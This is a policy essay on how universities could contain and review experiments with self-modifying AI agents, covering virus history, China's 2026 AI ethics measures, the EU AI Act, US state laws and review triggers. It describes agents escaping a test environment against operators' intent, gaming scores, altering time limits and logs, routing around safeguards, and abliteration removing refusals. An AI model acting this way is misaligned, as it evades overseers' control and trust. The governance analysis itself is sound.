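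When Cohen announced the results, the administrators banned further security experiments on the system. The ban also covered his plans to track viruses and strengthen passwords, which might have protected the system. He spent months negotiating over tests on other systems, and reports that one security officer refused even to read his proposals. We have only Cohen's account, and the administrators had good reason to worry about a machine that many people relied on. But they had no procedure for telling a dangerous experiment from a useful one, so they banned both. The University of Arizona's ban on autonomous workflows has the same weakness.

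Cohen also proved that no program can recognise every virus without error. His proof uses the same kind of contradiction as the halting problem. He constructed a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. Virus scanners are still useful because they only have to catch most of the viruses that people write.

Cohen's work on how viruses spread bears more directly on containment. If user A can pass programs to B, and B can pass them to C, a virus can travel from A to C even if A has no access to C's files. He concluded that where people share programs freely, only isolation gives complete protection. A reviewer of the student's project therefore has to ask what the container can reach and where the files the student takes out of it will go next.

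Five years later, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet without asking anyone for permission. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Morris released his on 2 November 1988 from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide where it came from. According to the appeals court's judgment in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely answer yes, so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven when it received that answer.

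That number was a bad mistake, because the worm approached computers far more often than Morris had expected. A computer it approached 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies. Machines across the country slowed down or crashed. A common but rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Once Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message with instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

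The Morris worm case was partly misuse and partly a containment failure. Morris deliberately entered other people's computers, and a jury convicted him for it, but most of the damage came from an error in his design. The worm had no goals and did not learn. It only followed its instructions, but it did so faster than anyone could respond and over the network that people needed for the response.

Cornell's commission of inquiry reported in 1989 that Morris had acted alone and had broken his department's rules on research computers. It also found that he had made little effort to stop the worm and had told nobody in a position of responsibility. Cornell's policies on computer abuse covered its central machines but not those of its departments, and the commission recommended a policy for the whole university. Many universities still have this gap, so a rule for the central cluster doesn't cover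 a student who runs her agent on a machine under her desk.

In 2003 the University of Calgary began a course in which senior students wrote viruses and other malicious software to learn how to defend against them. Antivirus companies protested that a university shouldn't teach such skills. John Aycock, who taught the course, and Ken Barker described the precautions in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (2004). The students worked in a locked laboratory whose computers had no connection to any outside network, and rules barred them from taking their programs out of the room.

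Calgary's laboratory shows that a university can contain dangerous software work instead of banning it. Isolation was easy there because a virus exercise needs nothing from outside the laboratory. The student could work the same way with a downloaded model and a fixed set of exercises, but a laboratory that rents its model from a company can't, because the agent must connect to that company at every step. The locked room also couldn't contain what the students had learned, which was the antivirus companies' main objection.

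### Where the comparison with biology holds and where it fails

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of the open-weight models universities download. A barrier failed, but this was not simply an accident, because the agents also acted against their operators' intent. A US university would not need approval from an IRB, an IBC or a dual-use committee to run such a test. In Germany, the researchers should probably consult a KEF, because agents that can attack networks could be misused. The committee might then focus on who would receive the results and not ask how well the test environment was sealed.

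Biosafety is a good model for several parts of the problem. Someone outside the project approves the barriers before work starts. The barriers become stronger as the hazard grows, so harmless work stays easy, and the laboratory reports near misses. Researchers must also stop work if an organism becomes more dangerous than expected. The same rule suits a self-modifying agent, provided that a program can stop the agent when no researcher is watching.

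Software has some advantages over pathogens in containment research. A researcher can pause an agent, save its exact state and run it again from the same point, which is impossible with an epidemic in a group of ferrets. She can also record every command. Before the real experiment, she can test the container by having a strong agent attack it a thousand times, while releasing Ebola virus to test a laboratory's containment would be too dangerous.

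The comparison fails most clearly over copying. A laboratory can count its vials of a virus, guard them and destroy them. Only two centres in the world have the World Health Organization's approval for research with the smallpox virus, according to the U.S. Government's 2024 policy. Nobody could confine an open-weight model to two centres once people had downloaded it, because each copy is perfect, costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. For software, publishing is therefore much harder to reverse than running an experiment.

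Networks are another difference between containing AI systems and containing pathogens. A pathogen has to travel through air, water or bodies, and doctors often have days to trace the people it reached, while a program can cross the world in a second. AI researchers also often want a network connection to install software, rent a model or share results, whereas biologists gain nothing by leaving a laboratory door open. AI researchers will be under constant pressure to make exceptions, and each exception gives an agent something to try. An agent could search for gaps deliberately, which a bacterium can't do even if evolution makes it hardier.

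Finally, AI research has no agreed list of dangerous systems. The older American rules for biology named 15 agents and toxins, so a PI could quickly check whether the rules might apply. The government has now dropped that list because it wants to judge the risk of each experiment, and some scientists already find the new rules vague. AI researchers would have to start with similarly vague rules. A list of named models would be out of date within months, and the same model can be harmless as a chatbot but dangerous as an agent with a terminal and a network connection. A biosafety officer can look up the recommended containment level for tuberculosis, but somebody has to work out the level for the student's agent from the model, the tools and the access it will have that night.

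## National laws and academic freedom

No AI law in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires a university to work out what precautions the student's agent needs. China comes closest to such a requirement. Its universities must review AI research that may raise ethical risks, even if it has no human participants, and reviewers must consider whether the system is controllable.

### China's compulsory review

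The Chinese system starts from general measures for ethics review in all the sciences. The Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部) and nine other bodies introduced them in a notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), which is dated 7 September 2023 and which the ministry published a month later. According to CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, the measures require review of research on people or their data, of animal experiments, and of other research that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The American Common Rule has no equivalent of this last category, which could cover a program running alone in a container.

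In 2026, ten Chinese government bodies added trial measures for AI, which took effect on the day they were issued. Sources disagree on the date. 中国科学院物理研究所's *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin of the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprints the Chinese text, which gives 20 March as the date of issue. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* gives the same date. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced the measures about two weeks later, on 3 April, and SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* gives 2 April.

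The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部) explains how the two sets of rules fit together in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026). The general measures supply the basic procedure, and the AI measures adapt the scope, the application papers and the review criteria. The AI measures also add controllability to the 2023 list of principles, which includes well-being, fairness and the reasonable control of risks. Controllability was already in the ministry's draft of August 2025, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*.

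China's measures on AI ethics review tell universities to set up an ethics committee in line with Article 4 of the general measures, 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023). That article requires a committee only if the university's research in fields such as medicine or AI touches ethically sensitive areas. A university without a suitable committee must send its projects to an outside service centre for review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial translation of the AI measures in full, overstates the requirement by describing committees as compulsory for every university engaged in AI development.

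A committee must include specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members, together covering all these backgrounds, must attend each review meeting. These rules address one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaints about ethics committees, that their members often lack the expertise to judge AI research.

The head of the project submits an application describing the aims, staff, funding, algorithms, sources of data, methods of testing and expected products and users. It also assesses the ethical risks, sets out plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies, and includes a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The student could supply all of this in a few pages. But the list doesn't include what the system may change in itself or what it can reach over a network, so a careful applicant would have to add those points to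 her risk assessment unprompted.

| Procedure | When it applies | Who decides | Time limit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Research within the scope of the measures | A meeting of at least five members | 30 days from accepting the application | Generally at least every 12 months |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up without major changes | Two or more members | 30 days | As the committee's own rules provide |
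| Expert re-examination | Activities on a national list | The committee, guided by an outside expert group | 30 days for the committee, then 30 for the experts | Generally at least every six months |
| Emergency | Public emergencies | The committee | Generally 72 hours, or 36 if experts must also review | Closer tracking |

The committee can approve a project, reject it, or require changes and then review it again (修改后再审). Under the third option, a laboratory can't start work until the project passes the second review. Geopolitechs translates this option as "approval after modification", which leaves out that review. Applicants have three working days to appeal. If the appeal has good grounds, the committee has seven working days to decide again.

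After approval, the head of the project must report changes in the ethical risk, and the committee can suspend or stop the work. But between annual checks, the committee depends on the researchers to report changes, and more than 200 runs as long as Liu and colleagues' would fit in that time.

### Testing the controllability criterion on a coding agent

It is debatable whether the student would have to apply. Her agent solves public programming exercises, and Article 2 doesn't list damage to other people's files as a risk, although an agent that disrupted many computers could threaten public order. Because the article covers research that "may" pose the listed risks, a cautious university would probably assume it covers her project. However, the student makes the first judgement herself, and her wish to start tonight gives her a reason to decide that she doesn't need to apply.

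When a researcher applies, Article 15(3), on controllability and trustworthiness, directs reviewers to consider whether the system is robust enough for open environments, extreme situations and interference. They also consider whether users can control, guide and intervene in it, and whether the researchers have plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies.

Robustness is hard to assess because test results for the first version may not hold for edited versions. A sealed container with fixed exercises also reproduces little of the open environment that the criterion covers. Robustness can make an agent harder to control. An agent that works around failed tools is robust, but it may treat a safeguard that blocks a command as another failed tool and work around that too.

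The part about users is hard to apply to the experiment because the agent has no users. If the committee counts the student as the user, she passes easily, since she wrote the instructions and can stop the job. If only later customers count, the question can't be answered. ISO/IEC avoid this problem by referring to a "controller", who doesn't have to be a user.

The Chinese wording is also ambiguous. Geopolitechs translates it as requiring that users be able to control the "basic operation" of the system, but the Chinese can equally mean that users must have basic controls, such as a stop command. The student's working kill switch satisfies this weaker reading. The stronger reading would require her to be able to direct what the agent does, and she can't claim to direct the edits it makes while she sleeps.

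The requirement to plan for monitoring and emergencies is the most useful part of the measures, because it applies whether or not a system has users. The ministry adds that reviewers should check whether control and emergency plans are appropriate and workable. A plan to check the log each morning would fail that test if the agent can rewrite the log overnight. But the measures set no deadline for a person or program to respond, so a committee could accept such a plan without breaking any rule.

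In the earlier example, the agent stopped recording its failed commands and saved a new version where strangers could download it. Article 15's separate item on traceability, which includes log management, would cover the altered log more reliably than the controllability criterion. Neither item mentions copies that leave the laboratory. Reviewers who thought of such copies could raise them under emergency planning.

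Outside experts would probably not see the project. Their list, in an annex to the measures, covers the development of:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and programs that can mobilise society or guide public opinion;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

The student's agent may be highly autonomous in the ordinary sense, since it works all night without approval. Under ISO/IEC's stricter vocabulary, it would count only as automated, because people fixed its goal. The annex doesn't define the term, but the agent stays off the list either way because solving exercises isn't a setting with safety risks. An identical agent would go on the list if the laboratory meant to use it in a power station.

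This way of choosing projects makes sense for products, because a fault in a power station can kill people. It works less well for research on agents that can leave their intended setting. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, so a committee could reasonably ask the experts to review a project on an agent that attacks computer networks. But the word doesn't cover a general coding agent that might acquire the same skills by accident.

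### How universities have started to apply the rules

The evidence so far consists mostly of charters and pilot schemes. 中国科学技术大学苏州高等研究院 (2026), the Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, issued a charter for its ethics committee on 17 April. The committee must approve projects that raise questions of AI ethics before they begin, and no administrator may bypass it to approve a project. Anyone who starts research in a sensitive field without review faces penalties. The charter cites the general measures of 2023 but not the AI measures, probably because the institute's leaders had approved the charter in January.

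It doesn't explain which projects raise questions of AI ethics. It requires a new review if adjustments to the experimental plan, changes in the outside environment or similar causes may have altered the risk. An agent's edit to its own code is neither an adjustment to the plan nor an outside change. The committee could still treat it as a similar cause, but the student might honestly think she had nothing to report.

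Some rules have a wider scope. Guidance on the general measures from Chongqing's science and technology bureau (重庆市科学技术局, 2024) makes AI research and development a separate category for ethics review. The student would find it harder to argue in Chongqing that her project needs no review.

Reviewers at Fudan University in Shanghai are getting help from AI. The university's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a system that checks applications for missing documents, identifies ethical risks and drafts review reports. Its developers focused on medical AI in response to the new measures, and say the system assists committees rather than replacing them. For basic research, the earlier version covered participants, consent, privacy, data use, and risks and benefits. A tool trained on such cases may well process the student's form faster without detecting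 that her agent can write to its own monitoring program.

Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that selected provinces would try out the measures and guide institutions in setting up committees. The provinces have many institutions to guide. 夏, 王 and 葛 (2026), in *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设*, cite a count of 1,365 universities with undergraduate programmes across China in June 2025.

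Compulsory review may not always be serious. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, a legal analysis from Beihang University, 赵 (2025) describes Chinese ethics review as often a formality and blames unclear scope, standards and procedures. The AI measures, which came after the paper, have made the procedure clearer, but the standards are still vague. In *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026), Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics for China's industry and information technology sector, calls for turning abstract principles into measurable indicators. A national society for science and technology ethics, founded at Fudan in November, may help, as it will work on norms and standards (WAM, *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation*, 2026).

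None of these documents describes a committee's decision on a self-modifying agent. Without a few published decisions, which could be anonymized, it is unclear whether reviewers treat controllability as more than a formality.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union took the opposite approach to research. Article 2(6) of its AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. According to the Act's introductory text, these exclusions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

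Either exclusion would probably cover the overnight experiment, because it is research and the researcher has released nothing. The Act's definition of AI includes systems that keep learning during use, but this doesn't matter if the experiment is excluded from the whole Act. The exclusions don't depend on how dangerous the system is, so they apply equally to a university's agent trained to break into networks and one trained to sort photographs. Other laws still apply, including those on data protection and computer crime.

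Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which broadly means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If the student lets her agent submit repairs to live software projects, as the Minnesota researchers did with their flawed code, she might lose that article's protection. But Article 2(6) has no such limit, and she could argue that her agent still exists only for research. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about which provision takes precedence.

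Losing the exclusion wouldn't necessarily create many duties either. The Act's detailed rules for real-world tests cover high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Such tests need a plan approved by the authorities and, generally, the informed consent of participants. They can last up to six months, with one extension. A coding agent that repairs free software is not normally high-risk. The student might have to tell the software's maintainers that they were dealing with an AI system, which would improve on Minnesota's experiment but wouldn't make the agent easier to stop.

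The Act's research exclusions don't protect a model once it goes on the market. A free model counts as on the market if the supplier provides it in the course of a commercial activity. This probably includes a university offering a model through a spin-off company, but not a doctoral student posting the same model's weights alongside her thesis. The provider of a general-purpose model on the market has duties such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training material. Open-source release reduces these duties unless the model is among the most powerful.

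The student's evolved scaffold would face even less regulation, because she trained no model and the Act largely exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. If a company builds a high-risk product with her scaffold, most of the duties fall on the company. This is fair when the company is honest, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the scaffold and comes too late to stop an agent from escaping before release.

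### American state laws and Britain's announcements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The eight processors in Liu and colleagues' experiment would need about 990 years to perform that many. A university that fine-tunes another developer's very large model isn't covered either, unless it performs that many operations itself.

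SB 53 has no general exemption for academic research. Universities fall outside it because their computers are too small to train frontier models. The law imposes extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Many large universities exceed that figure, so one that trained a frontier model could face the same duties as a large company. It would have to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone. If an agent only deleted a colleague's data, the incident would not meet that definition.

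New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of large developers "to the extent" that they engage in academic research. This exempted only their research, so a university selling access to a frontier model couldn't have relied on it. Amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to California's, and a university that wants to rely on the exemption would need to check the amended wording. Few universities will need the exemption, because the New York act, like California's, is aimed at frontier models.

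A university in Illinois should check how SB 315 defines a developer and whether it exempts research. If SB 315 covers only those who train frontier models, it won't apply to the student's project.

In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a government committee on AI in November 2026. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, the country's AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that laboratories already use their own AI systems to make the next generation, and that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. The institute also reported finding no reliable evidence that existing methods would be enough to control much more powerful systems.

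Burnham also proposed four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies: transparency, control at every level, beneficial uses of AI, and independent verification of developers' risk management. The report doesn't mention universities, and principles for an international summit place no duties on them. If the government later turns "independent verification" into law, the effect on universities will depend largely on whether a "developer" has to be a company. The student develops an AI system in the everyday sense, but the letter's warning was about the laboratories that build new generations of models.

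### The objection from academic freedom

Governments have legal reasons for leaving research alone as well as political ones. A researcher who opposes compulsory review could argue as follows:

1. Academic freedom protects the choice of questions and methods as well as the right to publish.
2. Building and running a self-modifying agent is research in this sense.
3. A duty to get approval first restricts this freedom, even if committees approve nearly everything.
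4. Such a restriction is justified only if it protects something equally important from a real danger and no milder measure would work.
5. Nobody has shown that university experiments with self-modifying agents pose such a danger, or that milder measures would fail.
6. So neither governments nor universities may make review of these experiments compulsory.

German law strongly supports the claim that methods are protected. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, the constitution, states that "research and teaching shall be free". Parliament can't restrict this freedom by ordinary law for just any legitimate purpose, as it can with many other basic rights. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the freedom covers the research question, the method, the evaluation of the results and their publication. Researchers can invoke it against their own state university. This is why the KEFs' decisions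 on security-relevant research are advisory.

Legal protection for academic freedom is weaker and less clear in the United States. The Constitution doesn't mention it. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court called it "a special concern of the First Amendment", which protects speech, but that case was about teachers' political loyalty, not experiments. *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000) is a closer parallel because it concerned a rule on computer use. Professors in Virginia challenged a law that required state employees to get permission before viewing sexually explicit material on state computers, and a federal appeals court upheld it. The court added that if the Constitution protects academic freedom beyond the rights of ordinary citizens, this protection belongs to the university and not to individual professors. On that view, a university is using its academic freedom when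 it reviews its own researchers' agents, but a state that orders the review may be interfering with that freedom.

Running an agent is clearly research under the German definition. In the United States, it matters whether the researcher is publishing code or running it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption software online, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But American courts have let governments regulate what code does. A rule that requires a closed network is therefore much easier to defend than a rule against publishing the scaffold, because connecting an agent to somebody's server doesn't express an opinion.

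It is hard to deny that prior approval restricts research. A 30-day wait is 18 times as long as Liu and colleagues' 40-hour run, and a student with a deadline may choose another topic. A committee can also use its power for purposes unrelated to safety. CSET describes the Chinese draft as requiring committees to confirm that AI doesn't "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The final measures likewise require outside experts to review systems that could guide public opinion. A broad criterion such as "public order" would carry a similar risk elsewhere, because the people who apply it will change.

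German courts have accepted restrictions on academic freedom that protect other constitutional values, such as life and health. In 1978 the Constitutional Court considered a university law from the state of Hesse that required academics to think about the social consequences of their findings and to inform a university body of results that could seriously endanger people if used irresponsibly. The court upheld these duties but interpreted them narrowly. The case supports requiring academics to consider consequences and report dangerous results, but it doesn't establish that a university may forbid an experiment.

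In 2010 the court went further on uncertain dangers. It upheld rules on genetically modified organisms, including a public register of sites and strict liability, which also affected scientists' field trials. It held that lawmakers didn't need empirical proof that the organisms were dangerous, partly because people may be unable to recall them once they have spread. Published software may also be impossible to recall. The decision makes it harder to insist that lawmakers prove self-modifying agents are dangerous before regulating them, though burdens like those it upheld must still be proportionate to the risk.

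The fifth premise is persuasive for the student's agent, which has a fixed set of exercises and no network, but much less so for an agent that a laboratory trains to attack computers and connects to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and reached another company's systems. The incident shows that such an escape can happen, but it is little help in estimating how often a university should expect one, because those agents were far stronger than anything on most university clusters.

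The objection can also be made on moral grounds, without relying on any constitution. Researchers find useful things that committees wouldn't have predicted, and research on control needs some dangerous experiments. After Fred Cohen demonstrated his virus, administrators banned tests that might have helped defend against viruses. A review system that made such work slow or embarrassing could leave universities knowing less about uncontrollable systems without reducing the number of those systems, because companies would go on building them.

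### The reply from existing limits

Researchers already accept binding limits in other fields. Clinical trials in Germany need an ethics committee's approval, and anyone who works with dangerous pathogens generally needs a permit. EU law requires authorities to evaluate and authorise animal experiments before they start. In the United States, biosafety committees can block some genetic experiments. If researchers were free to use any method, a doctor could infect patients without their consent. Few people think these rules have abolished academic freedom.

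This reply refutes the strongest form of the objection, that prior approval is always wrong. It also shows that research can be restricted even when it has no human participants. Germany added animal protection to its constitution in 2002. Until then the constitution had guaranteed freedom of research without mentioning animals, and there had been years of dispute over whether authorities could refuse an animal experiment on ethical grounds. A law on AI agents wouldn't need such an amendment to protect people's lives, health and property, because the constitution already protects these.

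In the United States, the Common Rule and the NIH's biosafety rules rest mainly on conditions attached to public money. They are precedents for a funder requiring review, but not for a government requiring it of a student with free software and no grant. A university can more easily set conditions on the use of its own computers, but if nobody can do AI research without them, refusing access has much the same effect as a ban.

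The older rules were also based on stronger evidence. Researchers had harmed patients, and laboratory workers had caught the diseases they studied. The recorded incidents with self-modifying agents at universities are mostly cases of agents gaming their scores or altering their time limits. These incidents justify precautions in the laboratory, but they are weak evidence for requiring every project to have a licence.

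These precedents also don't settle what the researcher has to prove. A biosafety committee can check doors, airflow and training against published standards. A rule allowing only agents proven to be controllable would ban nearly all of them, because nobody can prove this for a large language model that edits its own scaffold. A duty to show that the container is closed and that a program will end the run would restrict research far less, and the student could comply in an afternoon. Under Germany's proportionality test, a government would have to explain why this duty wasn't enough before it demanded more.

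Existing limits help least with publication, because most govern how scientists do an experiment and leave them free to report it. In late 2011, American biosecurity advisers recommended that two papers on bird flu appear without key details, but a few months later they agreed that revised versions could be published in full. Publishing software can be more dangerous than experimenting with it, since publication gives other people the working system. Publication is also the step that *Junger v. Daley* and the German court's 1973 decision protect most clearly. A university may therefore find it easiest to justify compulsory limits on how the student runs her agent, although the scaffold she publishes afterwards may do more harm.

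## How a university could select and review projects

A university that wants to limit experiments like the student's overnight run first has to find them, and the forms that researchers already complete won't help much. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), for example, includes a conference checklist with a question about ethics approval. The researchers correctly answered "N/A" because the question covers only human subjects, and they were studying agents that improve themselves.

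The university therefore needs its own trigger, a stated feature of a project that requires the researcher to seek review. Researchers will decide for themselves, often in a hurry, whether the trigger covers their project, and if they decide it doesn't, probably nobody else will check.

### Five triggers and six projects

A university could choose among at least five kinds of trigger:

- **Technique:** the system's own output specifies changes to its code, weights or instructions.
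- **Measured capability:** the system scores above a set level on a test of a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers.
- **Training compute:** the researchers train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations.
- **Permissions:** the system can use an open network, passwords, money or laboratory equipment without a person approving each use.
- **Setting:** the system acts on people outside the research team, on live services or on physical materials.

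A university could test its selection criteria on six example projects. A recommender suggests articles to a library's users and adjusts its weights after each click. A hyperparameter search tries training settings overnight. A student's coding agent rewrites its scaffold in a sealed container. Another agent works on a research question for a week with open access to the internet. In a safety study, researchers train a small model to sabotage code, then check whether a monitoring program detects it. In a chemistry laboratory, an AI system chooses reactions and robots carry them out.

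| Project | Technique | Capability | Compute | Permissions | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender that learns online | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hyperparameter search | No | No | No | No | No |
| Self-rewriting coding agent | Yes | Perhaps, after some edits | No | No | No |
| Agent with open internet access | No | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberately misaligned model | No | Perhaps | No | No | No |
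| AI-run chemistry laboratory | No | Perhaps | No | Yes | Yes |

A committee concerned with control would want to review the last four projects, but no single trigger reliably selects them all. The setting trigger also selects the recommender, which doesn't need this kind of review because an ethics committee can protect its users and the operator can restore the previous day's weights if the suggestions go wrong. No trigger selects the hyperparameter search, which doesn't need this review either. But a loosely worded technique trigger, covering "any system that improves automatically", would select this search and most other machine learning too.

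The safety study is harder to screen. Its model is small, its container is closed and its permissions are ordinary, but researchers have deliberately made the model harmful and might later publish its weights. The simplest remedy is to ask researchers whether they have trained or instructed a system to deceive, sabotage or attack.

Safety researchers could object that this question singles out people trying to make AI safer, and that review would deter them. There is little evidence either way. The ban on Fred Cohen's virus experiments is a single case from the 1980s, and Stanford's survey on ethics review didn't examine safety research separately. A university could promise safety researchers an answer within two working days if the weights stay in a closed container. That may still be too slow, which the university could check by recording how many researchers give up while they wait.

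### Self-modification as a trigger

The technique trigger catches work that every other trigger may miss. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a team from six American universities gave an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a workspace for running code. The team blocked ordinary training, so the model had to work out new values for its weights and write them in. It could run itself 20 times to test an edit. A program then checked the edit on problems that the model couldn't read, and the model decided whether to submit it.

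In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI models, and the workspace had no network access. A committee that selected projects only by their computing power or internet access would not have reviewed this one.

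Self-modification doesn't make a system dangerous, however. Smaller models in the same family mostly failed or damaged themselves. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 9-billion-parameter model submitted one that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), each edited model wrote the next edit, which is closer to recursive self-improvement. After five generations, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by only 1.45 percentage points.

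Small edits should not be exempt from review, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a model that changed 16 of its own numbers and raised its score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.0% to 24.2%. A "yes" to the technique question means that tests from before the run may no longer apply. Reviewers should then talk with the researcher, without presuming that the project is dangerous.

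### Compute thresholds and university budgets

Legislators favor compute thresholds because developers can calculate the number of operations before they start training. The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that in April 2025 about 30 public models exceeded the European threshold and two the Californian one.

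Universities are far below both thresholds. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations a second, four would take about 200 years to reach the European threshold.

The cost is equally far beyond a university's means. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports a training run that cost about €500,000 and used 5.7 × 10²² operations. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about €88 million, and one of 10²⁶ almost €900 million.

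A lower compute threshold would still miss some self-learning research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, one of which would require licensing or monitoring starting at 10²² operations. Four GPUs could reach that number in ten weeks, so this rule would cover some ordinary university training. But a five-hour session of self-rewriting on one GPU takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

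Removing a model's safeguards can take even less computing. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models, lists a trial of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests. The trial took 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

| Activity or threshold | Operations | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One abliteration trial | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | 51 minutes |
| One self-rewriting session (estimate) | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 75 minutes |
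| Lowest of the proposed licensing thresholds | 10²² | 10 weeks |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10²² | 14 months |
| Thomson's large model | 4.6 × 10²³ | 9 years |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 200 years |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 2,000 years |

If a university instead counted the operations that the original developer used to train a downloaded model, it would review the wrong projects. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, so a historian who used this model to summarise letters would need a review. The student's much smaller model might well stay below the threshold even while it rewrote its scaffold all night.

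*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that compute may be most useful as an initial filter, because better data and design can make a model more capable without more compute. At a university, nearly all projects would pass even this filter, so one line about compute on the form is enough.

The same figures support a common objection to special review, that university systems are too weak to matter. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this objection in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers they wrote were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from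 Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) also argue that self-improvement with serious consequences requires frontier models, large datasets and extensive computing power.

This is a good reason to doubt that a university agent will set off runaway self-improvement, but a weaker reason to ignore smaller harms. An agent that can't choose a good research question may still be able to delete a colleague's data or break into a badly protected server. Weak university hardware also didn't restrict Kirgis and colleagues, led from Princeton University, to weak models, because they rented Claude Opus 4.8 and repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether the smaller harms justify a few hours of review is a matter of judgement, because nobody has counted how often university agents cause them.

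### What a system may use and where it acts

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also shows why the form should cover permissions. Their agents had six days, $3,000 in credits for calling AI models, separate GPU credits, a virtual machine and access to the open web. The researchers did not train a frontier model or ask the agents to rewrite themselves, so a committee that selected projects for review by technique or compute would have missed this one.

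A researcher can answer a question about permissions by checking the system's settings, without predicting what the system will do. The trigger would catch too much if it covered every network connection, because many harmless programs download software packages. An approved list of download sites would exempt most of these.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends keeping AI research agents in strict sandboxes, without web access or the ability to acquire computing power by themselves, and treating self-improvement research as a special case because of its risks. Strict sandboxing is a sensible default, but an absolute rule would have prevented the Princeton experiment, which was meant to find out what agents could do with a researcher's usual resources. The committee should therefore review projects that give agents broad permissions, and could allow those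 permissions if the experiment needs them.

Measured capability is a more direct sign of danger, but it is hard to use for selecting projects. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. One way to reach "Critical" is to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A university has no comparable staff to measure against, and confirming the faster pace would take months.

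The student could instead test the system on a short set of hacking exercises, but the result might be out of date after the system next edits itself. Such a test is more useful once a project is under review, because a committee can compare scores from before and after the run and require stronger barriers if the scores rise.

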